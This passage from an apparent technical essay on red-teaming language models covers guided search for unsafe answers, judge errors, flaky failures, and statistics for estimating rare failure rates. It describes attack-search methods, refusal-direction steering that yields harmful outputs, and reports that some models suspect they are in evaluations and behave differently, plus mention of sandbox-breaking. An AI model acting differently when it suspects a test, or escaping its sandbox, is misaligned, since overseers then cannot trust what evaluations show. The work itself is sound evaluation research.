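When Sorokin and colleagues tested STELLAR on safety, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during the search and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the stored answers. The second check may catch some errors, but a model that misjudged an answer once is likely to misjudge it again. Sorokin and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on question-answer pairs from a dataset, not on answers the search had found. The same judge also labelled the failures for random search, but the comparison is still unfair if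 guided search is better at finding the judge's mistakes, because part of STELLAR's advantage would then be false failures.

A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first judge has flagged the 2,088 answers above, and the second has the same error rates.

| Second judge's mistakes on safe answers | Unsafe answers flagged by both | Safe answers flagged by both | Correct share |
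|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first judge's | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Repeats half of the first judge's | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

People can read a random sample of the flagged answers to estimate directly what share were flagged correctly. To test whether guided search exploits the judge's errors, the sample should mix answers from guided and random search, and the readers should not be told which is which. A lower share of correctly flagged answers for guided search would mean that it had learned to exploit those errors.

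EvoTox has the best human check of these tools, the toxicity ratings by psychologists and psychotherapists mentioned earlier. Corbo and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the final generations of their searches and mixed them with the answers to the original seed questions. The 30 raters did not steer the search, and 15 of them read each answer. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gap between their ratings of the two groups of answers was far too large for this to matter.

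*A Coin Flip for Safety*, described earlier, found the opposite of EvoTox, with people rating 78% of the flagged answers harmless. The results may differ because toxicity is largely a matter of tone, which a reader can see in the text, whereas dangerous-sounding instructions may contain nothing useful. EvoTox's result therefore supports searches for toxic language more than searches for dangerous information.

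*ToxSearch* may show the same problem. Text patterns identified the original model's replies to 25 of the 437 elite prompts as invalid, mainly refusals. If the prompts were selected as elite because of these replies, the toxicity classifier scored some refusals fairly high, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the question.

In their November 2026 study, Shelar and Desell multiply a refusal's moderation score by 0.85. This makes refusals less likely to outscore compliant answers, but a refusal with a moderation score of 0.8 would still get 0.68 and beat a compliant answer with 0.6. They use a moderation service whose provider can change the model behind it, and they leave independent safety judgments to future work.

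### One lucky sample

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 1%. About ten will produce a failure, so their observed failure rate will be 100%, while the rate for the other 990 will be 0%. If the tester tries those ten once more each, every prompt still has a 1% chance of failing, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them does.

The first round cannot distinguish this case from one in which ten prompts really are different, because all three sets of prompts below produce ten failures on average.

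| 1,000 prompts | Average failures in the first round | Failure rate of those prompts when retested |
|---|---|---|
| All fail 1% of the time | 10 | 1% |
| 100 fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 10 | 10% |
| 10 always fail, the rest never | 10 | 100% |

If prompt i has a failure rate of pᵢ, it enters the selected group with probability pᵢ and then fails again with probability pᵢ. The expected retest rate is therefore approximately

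Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

The ten unsafe answers in the first set are real failures, and they are evidence that the model fails on about 1% of prompts like these. It would be a mistake to conclude that these ten prompts are more likely than the others to cause a failure.

A guided search builds on that mistake by using the ten prompts as parents. In the first set, their offspring are no more likely to fail than other prompts. A search that never updates a prompt's recorded score also keeps a prompt that scored high by chance at the top until an even luckier one replaces it.

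Graded scores have the same problem. Let m be the average score of all prompts, and let V and E again be the variance between prompts and between runs of one prompt. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a prompt that scored s will on average score

m + V/(V + E) × (s − m)

when retested. With m = 0.2 and equal variances, a prompt that scored 0.34 falls to 0.27.

*ToxSearch* scores each prompt once, with "no resampling". STELLAR bases its final verdict on the stored answer, so it cannot show whether a failure was a chance result. EvoTox's human ratings have the same limitation, because the raters read answers from the search rather than new ones. Shelar and Desell name repeated sampling as future work.

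Software testers have long faced a similar problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail without any change to the program. Shamshiri and colleagues re-ran their generated tests on the corrected programs and removed flaky ones until all the remaining tests had passed five times in a row. On average, 21% of the tests generated by Randoop, one of the tools they used, were flaky.

A tester of language models can do the reverse and keep the prompts that fail again. If the rule is at least three failures in ten new samples, a prompt that fails half the time is kept about 95% of the time, whereas one that fails 1% of the time is kept about once in 9,000 retests. Retesting ten prompts takes 100 queries, a small addition to a search of 1,000. The rule would reject most prompts that fail 10% of the time, so a tester who wants to keep those needs more samples.

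The original answer must not count as one of the new samples, because the search selected the prompt for that answer. If it were counted, a prompt that fails in the search and in none of ten retests would appear to have a failure rate of 1 in 11, or 9%.

Some failures may have little to do with the prompt. Sorokin and colleagues found nine types of failure in BMW's industrial navigation system. One type was a failed call to the system itself, and STELLAR accounted for 91% of those failed calls. Such a fault is worth reporting, but the same request may work when repeated.

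### Other models and later versions

*ToxSearch* also tests transfer between models. Shelar and Desell ran the 437 prompts they had evolved on Llama 3.1 8B once on each of six other models.

| Model | Average toxicity score | Invalid replies, mainly refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (scores from the search) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
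| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

(The paper attributes both small Llama scores to the 1B model. The table gives the lower one to the 3B model, which the paper describes as the most resistant.)

The prompts kept some of their effect, and the highest score on each of the other models was between 0.40 and 0.54. The two smaller Llama models had a lower average score than the other four and refused far more often, which suggests that transfer was weaker within the Llama family, although the paper concludes that it was strongest there.

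It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the change of model. The prompts were selected by their scores on Llama 3.1 8B, and when a prompt occurred more than once, Shelar and Desell kept its highest score. They report no retest on that model. In the example above, where the average prompt scores 0.2 and half the variance is noise, these prompts would fall 21%, from 0.342 to 0.271, when retested on the same model. The drop on Qwen was 30%. The real share of noise is unknown, but 437 more queries to Llama 3.1 8B would have measured the effect, compared with the 2,622 used on the six other models together.

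A developer usually wants to know whether a failure will persist in the next version of the same model, and results on other companies' models are only a rough guide. The developer can rerun the found prompts on the new version, with several samples each, but this biases the comparison against the old version.

If an old and a new version of a model each always fail on 1% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are unrelated, ten failing prompts found on the old version will fail there every time, but each has a 1% chance of failing on the new one. The new version looks 100 times safer, although both have the same overall failure rate. Searching the new version and testing its failures on the old one would make the old one look safer. A fair comparison needs a separate search of each version with the same budget.

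### Repairs that fit only the known failures

Programs that repair code automatically often use search too. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested whether repairs hold beyond the tests used to find them, both for GenProg and for TrpAutoRepair, which tries single changes at random.

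The researchers used programs that students wrote in an introductory C course, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other from a correct solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to repair 778 faulty programs, and the researchers held back the generated tests.

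| Result | GenProg | TrpAutoRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one repair that passed every test the tool had used | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| Held-out tests passed by a repaired program, median | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Held-out tests passed by a repaired program, mean | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Every repair passed all the tests the tool was given, but the typical repaired program failed a quarter of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tended to break at least as much as it fixed. Repairs did better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, and worse when the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests checked it.

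The students' own corrections overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in another family of repair tools, which analyse the meaning of the code. Overfitting arose in each case because passing a limited set of tests became the goal. The instructor's versions of the programs in Smith and colleagues' study are only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact figures may not apply to large systems.

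The corresponding repair for a language model is to train it on the prompts that a search found, paired with safe answers. The model may then learn to refuse those prompts but still answer reworded versions unsafely, or it may start to refuse harmless requests that look similar. BMW's prototype already made the second mistake when it refused to "kill the fan".

Holding out a random tenth of the found prompts is a weak test for the first problem. Prompts from one search often descend from a few ancestors, so close relatives would end up on both sides of the split. A better test has three parts:

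1. Keep whole families of prompts out of the training, along with all prompts from at least one other search method.
2. Search the retrained model again with the original budget, and have a judge that played no part in the training check the results.
3. Measure how often the model refuses harmless requests before and after the training.

The second part matters most because the new search can adapt to the repair, whereas a fixed list of prompts cannot.

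The evidence so far suggests that training a model on the prompts a search finds helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the 2024 Rainbow Teaming paper, Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on prompts from their own search. This made the model safer, and a second search succeeded less often but still found unsafe answers. The result comes from an old, small model and the same kind of attack, so it doesn't show whether the training would protect a current model against a different method.

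The kind of repair matters too. In Shihab and Afrin's work, described earlier, repairing individual cases left a severe failure behind, whereas changing how the step scores were combined removed a cause that nearly all the failures shared. Training on found prompts may repair only individual cases or may remove a shared cause, and the only way to tell is to test the model with new attacks.

### Models that suspect a test

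All these checks can succeed in a test environment without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. The prompts may be unlike anything a user would send, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Recent models often voice the suspicion that they are being evaluated. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so more often than other recent Claude models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

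If a model behaves more carefully when a prompt looks like a test, a search will miss failures that users would meet. A model may also comply with a request because it looks like an exercise in which the answer can do no harm. A search would favour prompts that give this impression, and some of the failures it found would not occur in real use.

Comparing a model's behaviour with and without voiced suspicion doesn't settle the question, because the prompts that arouse suspicion differ in other ways too, and a model may suspect a test without saying so. If the model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, only about four runs in every 100 would be left for the group without it.

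Changing the setting would be more informative. The tester could run the requests from a sample of found failures in two settings, one bare and one with the conversation history, files and tools of a real session. People who know the product would first check whether they can tell the realistic versions from genuine sessions. If they can't, and the failure rates in the two settings differ, the setting affects the result. If the rates are the same, the failures at least don't depend on the bare format, although the model might still have recognised both settings as tests.

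### When one failure is enough

Many testers would reply that a reproducible failure is a real defect however they found it. A program that crashes on a strange file has a bug, even if no user has ever made such a file. The search method affects how many failures a tester finds, but it cannot make a working program crash.

A failure found by search holds beyond the search if it occurs again on new samples, the answer is confirmed to be harmful by people or against an independent standard, and someone could send the same input to the deployed system, with its filters and instructions in place. For deliberate misuse, the input doesn't need to be typical, because an attacker chooses it and can repeat it.

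The last condition rules out many apparent failures, even in ordinary software. Shamshiri and colleagues found that 46% of the failing tests from one commercial tool were false positives, often because they called private parts of a program directly or replaced other components with stand-ins. Similarly, a prompt that triggers unsafe behaviour only in the bare model is weak evidence that a product is unsafe if the product blocks that prompt before it reaches the model.

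One confirmed failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, and to justify looking for a cause. It isn't enough to show that one model is safer than another or that one search method is better than another. Those comparisons depend on counts of failures, so the counts must be reliable too. If a retest and an independent judge confirm 80% of the failures one method finds but only 30% of those another finds, 100 raw failures from the first method include 80 confirmed ones, while 200 from the second include only 60.

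The fourth premise is therefore not safe to assume, but testers can check much of it with little effort. A human check supported the judge's scores in EvoTox, and *ToxSearch*'s prompts kept some of their effect on other models. However, neither study, nor the STELLAR study, reports how often its prompts produce failures again on new samples. Until testers check this, the failures they find are best treated as candidates. Even confirming a failure doesn't show how often users will meet it, because a search targets the areas where failures are most common.

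## Rarity: from a found failure to a failure rate

On GPT-OSS-120B, about 17% of STELLAR's tests failed, compared with 2.3% of random feature combinations. Neither figure is the failure rate in use, because guided search deliberately departs from the operational distribution, and random search gives every feature combination the same probability, although real users produce some combinations more often than others.

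The rate a developer usually wants is

θ = Σ Q(x) p(x)

The failure rate is the sum of Q(x)p(x) over all inputs x, where Q(x) is the probability that a user sends x and p(x) is the probability that x causes a failure. A search finds inputs with a high p(x) but doesn't show how likely users are to send them. Eshra and colleagues likewise note that red teaming in general reveals where a model fails but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

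### The limits of random sampling

The simplest way to estimate θ is to draw n independent inputs from Q, run each once, and divide the number of failures by n. If nothing fails, the estimate is 0, but the tester can still calculate an upper bound. With a failure rate of θ, the probability that n tests contain no failures is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test runs would be free of failures, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 333. To show that it is below 1 in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million tests, which would take almost five years at five seconds each, one after another. Rates this low still matter, because a service that answers a billion requests a day would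 fail about 100 times a day at 1 in 10 million.

Estimating a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. To estimate a rate θ with a standard error of 10% of θ, a tester needs about 100/θ tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this means 10 million answers for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Bounds are also of little use for comparing two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The original and fine-tuned models typically produce no failures in 2,000 samples each, so both have an upper bound of 0.15%, which doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples to show that the fine-tuning had helped.

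If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would also flag about 600,000 safe outputs in 30 million tests, and someone would have to check these before claiming that there were no failures.

### Operational profiles

For ordinary software, testers describe Q with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system receives and how often each occurs. They then draw test inputs in those proportions, or test each kind separately and combine the results. The table gives an invented profile for an in-car assistant.

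| Kind of request | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000095 |
| With slang | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000049 |
| Long, with slang and misheard words | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |

The overall rate is the sum of the last column, about 1 in 6,300. A guided search would soon concentrate on the last row, where one test in ten fails. To convert that failure rate into a rate for the whole system, the tester has to know that such requests make up 0.1% of use. If their true share is 0.2%, the overall rate is 63% higher for the same assistant.

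A developer with a running service can estimate the shares from its logs, but the profile changes when users find new uses for a model or a new version attracts different users. Eshra and colleagues point to OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models on conversations like those in deployment but loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. Deliberate attacks don't fit an ordinary profile, so the relevant figure for them is the failure rate of the worst known prompt, not an average over typical users.

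### Testing as species discovery

Fuzzing is a form of software testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares it to an ecologist's survey of species. Each input belongs to one or more "species", such as the branches it executes or the error it triggers, and the tester wants to know the probability that the next input will reveal a new one. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, answers this from the sample alone:

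U(n) ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests. Suppose 1,000 random requests to the assistant produce 22 failures of five kinds, occurring 14, 5, 1, 1 and 1 times. The estimated probability that the next request reveals a new kind of failure is 3/1,000. The estimated failure rate is much higher, at 22/1,000, because most failures are of kinds already seen.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that even when no test has failed, the Good-Turing estimator gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error, since any error would be a new species. If the tests are independent, the 3/n rule usually gives a tighter bound. For example, if 10,000 tests run without a failure and 50 branches were executed only once, the Good-Turing bound is 0.005 and the 3/n bound is 0.0003. The species count is more useful for deciding whether further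 testing is likely to reveal anything new.

A tester of language models would first have to decide what counts as a species. If every differently worded answer is its own species, nearly every species occurs only once and the estimate stays near 1. Grouping answers by embedding solves that problem, but the estimate then depends on how broad the groups are.

Guided search biases the estimate because its tests are not independent draws from one distribution. In the example above, three kinds of failure each occurred once. If a search uses each of those three failures as a parent and produces ten more of the same kind, f₁ drops to 0, and so does the estimated chance of finding something new, even though the assistant has not changed. A search that rewards novelty or deletes near-duplicates can have the opposite effect, because it keeps many kinds at a count of one. A tester can avoid both problems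 by computing the estimate from a separate random sample.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for having done so. Let S be that sampling distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term of θ by S(x) changes nothing:

θ = Σ Q(x) p(x) = Σ S(x) × [Q(x)/S(x)] × p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from S, in which each failure counts with the weight w(x) = Q(x)/S(x). The tester therefore draws x₁ to xₙ from S, observes the answers o₁ to oₙ, and computes

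estimate of θ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) O(oᵢ)

On average this equals θ exactly, provided that S gives some probability to every input that can fail in use.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is long and full of slang, 10% of these requests fail, and no others do. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of containing a failure. The tester instead draws half of the 1,000 tests from the long slang requests and gives each of these a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of them fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of the rate. Random sampling would need about 5.3 million tests for the same precision.

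Now suppose the assistant also fails on 10% of requests that mix two languages. Such requests make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, so the true overall failure rate is 11 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about them, and S produces them only once in 100,000 draws. Each one's weight is 0.001/0.00001 = 100.

- In 999 of every 1,000 test runs, no mixed-language request fails. The estimate is still about 1 in 100,000, which is 11 times too low.
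- In the remaining run, one such failure adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, which becomes about 1 in 10. That is 900 times too high.

The average over all runs is correct, but no single run gives a value close to it. The runs that miss the second kind also look precise, because each contains about 50 failures with identical weights.

Testers often check the weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Fifty failures with a weight of 1 each have an effective size of 50, and adding one failure with a weight of 100 reduces it to about 2. The check flags the one run with the huge estimate, but not the 999 runs that missed the second kind of failure.

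Another safeguard is defensive sampling, which draws a share λ of the tests from Q itself. This keeps every weight below 1/λ and so prevents absurdly high estimates, but it seldom finds the failures that S misses. In the example, λ = 0.1 limits the weights to 10, but about 99% of runs still contain no mixed-language failure.

### Estimating how rare a failure is across inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first paper to state the problem formally for language models. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. The models in the paper always output the most probable next token, so only the input is random.

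Wu and Hilton tested three small models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model producing a particular target token as its next token. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to establish the true probabilities, and selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

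Two of the methods use importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate which tokens make the target more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from the GCG attack. Two further methods extrapolate from the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, without looking for examples of the target. The more successful of these splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

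Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability t by the loss t/e − ln(t/e) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
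| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Many estimates were exactly 0, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to known true probabilities.

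Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in practice would not have those true probabilities. They used the same models and distributions, so their study also concerns rarity across inputs, but they replaced the loss with

loss(t, e) = ∫ₜᵉ (u − t)(u + ε)^(−α) du

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and at higher values underestimates are penalized more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

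They also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. The estimator starts with typical activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's output. It discards those that score below a threshold, makes slightly varied copies of the rest, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

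The best estimator depended on the loss. At α = 1.5, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombining activations did better, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more. The importance samplers often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. A tester therefore needs to decide which error is worse before choosing an estimator, and for a catastrophic failure, overestimating is usually safer.

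Even the reference values are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The new method may also reach activations that don't correspond to any real text. Both studies concern single output tokens from tiny models, so their error figures are weak evidence about harmful answers from a current model.

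### Estimating how rare a failure is for one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often repeated answers to a fixed prompt are harmful. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge called harmful.

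| Model | One answer, sampling turned off | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but it probably mislabelled some of the rarest "harmful" answers.

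To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues steered the model so that it refused less often. They found a direction in its activations associated with refusal and partly removed it while the model wrote. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million. Angell and colleagues limited this accumulation by mixing the steered model with the original and by switching back to the original after the first few tokens, since the later tokens then have a ratio of exactly 1. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also moved the model further from the original and made the estimates more variable.

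With this method they matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their evidence is weaker for rarer events, because at 1 in 10,000 the reference sample of 10,000 answers contains only about one failure. They also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no failures, which biases the comparison. A request with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 has an 18% chance of being kept, and its reference value is then at least five times too high.

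Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event and monitoring the effective sample size during training. They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. They chose events that they could verify rather than safety failures. In one family of events, defined by the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, with training included.

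Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to a model's output probabilities until failures become common. They then estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate by either reweighting those failures or extrapolating the trend back to that model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where failures take a single form. On longer code, where failures take several forms, its estimates were sometimes far off because, as in the mixed-language example above, the altered model did not reproduce all of them.

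The failure rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 of the requests, and the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised the rate on Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.02% to 45%. To draw conclusions about a deployed system, a tester has to combine such rates over many inputs.

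### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

Jones and colleagues consider both kinds of rarity together. They measure the failure rate p(x) of each prompt in a random sample, then forecast the highest failure rate among many more prompts from the same distribution. Even if none of 1,000 sampled prompts fails more than 1 time in 1,000, the largest rates may follow a pattern that the tester can extrapolate to the larger set.

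The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Each prompt gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with its failure rate. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score s is close to a straight line:

ln P(ψ > s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example:

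| Share of prompts above the threshold | −ln p | Failure rate p at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They measured the failure rates of 100 to 1,000 requests at a time and forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000. To save queries, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful text as the failure rate. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the measured requests. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover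 the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the failure rates in that test were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

They also forecast the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

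1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

This can be high even if no single prompt fails often.

The method assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Prompts found by guided search violate this assumption, because the ten worst prompts from a search are far more extreme than the ten worst from a random sample of the same size. A line fitted to them would describe the search's prompts rather than users' prompts. Jones and colleagues also warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it searched in the wrong place.

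Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their own estimates and reliably predicted the worst rates among held-out rewordings. They report splitting the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most held-out prompts probably closely resembled some in the sample used for prediction. Predicting the worst rates for new topics would be harder.

### Can guided search supply the sampling distribution?

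Importance sampling needs a distribution in which failures are common, and guided search is good at finding where they are common. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. This requires both Q(x), the probability that a user sends the input, and S(x), the probability that the search generates it. An evolutionary search doesn't provide S(x). Whether it generates a given prompt depends on all the earlier selections, mutations and deleted duplicates, and nobody can sum the probabilities of every sequence of steps that could have led to that prompt.

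Kim and colleagues avoid this by searching for a distribution instead of individual inputs. They use maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, and define Q as the uniform distribution over about 100,000 versions of each problem. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for every value of every blank.
2. Draw a batch of problems and run the model on each.
3. Raise the probabilities of values that occur in failures, weighting each failure by Q(x)/S(x).
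4. Repeat, then mix the result with Q and draw the final sample from the mixture.

S(x) is easy to compute because it is a product of the probabilities of the individual values. The method works well when failures share a feature. On one problem, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another problem, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

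STELLAR's feature lists would suit this method, but two difficulties remain. If a batch contains no failures, step 3 changes nothing, so the method is random sampling until the first failure appears. Kim and colleagues left out model-problem combinations whose failures were too rare to observe. The weights also multiply across features. Suppose each of 13 features has ten equally likely values, and S gives one value of each feature a probability of 0.5. An input with none of the favoured values then has a weight of 1.8¹³, or about 2,100, so one such failure could dominate the estimate.

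For free-text prompts, the tester could define Q as the output of a language model trained on real requests, since such a model assigns a probability to every prompt. This would give a failure rate for simulated users, and its accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

Like Parulekar and Liu, Eshra and colleagues split a small probability into larger ones, but their guided search works with prompts and needs only the model's answers, not its weights. In their tests of excessively long answers, they draw 1,000 prompts from a reference distribution and keep the 10% with the longest answers. They then make small random changes to those prompts, accepting changes by a rule that preserves the proportions of the reference distribution above the current length threshold. An ordinary evolutionary search also selects and mutates prompts, but without this rule, so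 the prompts it finds don't show how common such prompts are in the reference distribution.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last group reached the target of 6,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and random sampling with the same number would have found about one answer that long. In four comparisons on more common events, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

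The reference distribution is artificial, however. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that the tool chooses by mapping random numbers to a small model's vocabulary. Changing the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The method also depends on graded scores. Answer length always varies, but a judge may give near-identical refusals the same score, in which case the top 10% is not well defined.

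A tester who has already found failures with an ordinary search could still use them to estimate a rate. The following procedure combines the methods above:

1. Define Q as a generator whose probabilities the tester can compute.
2. Fit S to the features of the confirmed failures, and ignore how many the search found.
3. Draw a new sample, half from S and half from Q, and run each prompt once.
4. Weight each failure by its probability under Q divided by its probability under the mixture.
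5. Use the half drawn from Q to calculate a separate bound for the kinds of failure that the search missed.

The last step limits what the tester can claim. With 30,000 tests, the procedure might estimate the known kinds of failure precisely, even if they occur only once in 10 million requests. But if the 15,000 tests from Q contain no other kind of failure, the upper bound on the combined rate of all the kinds the search missed is 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tests from Q, however good the search was.
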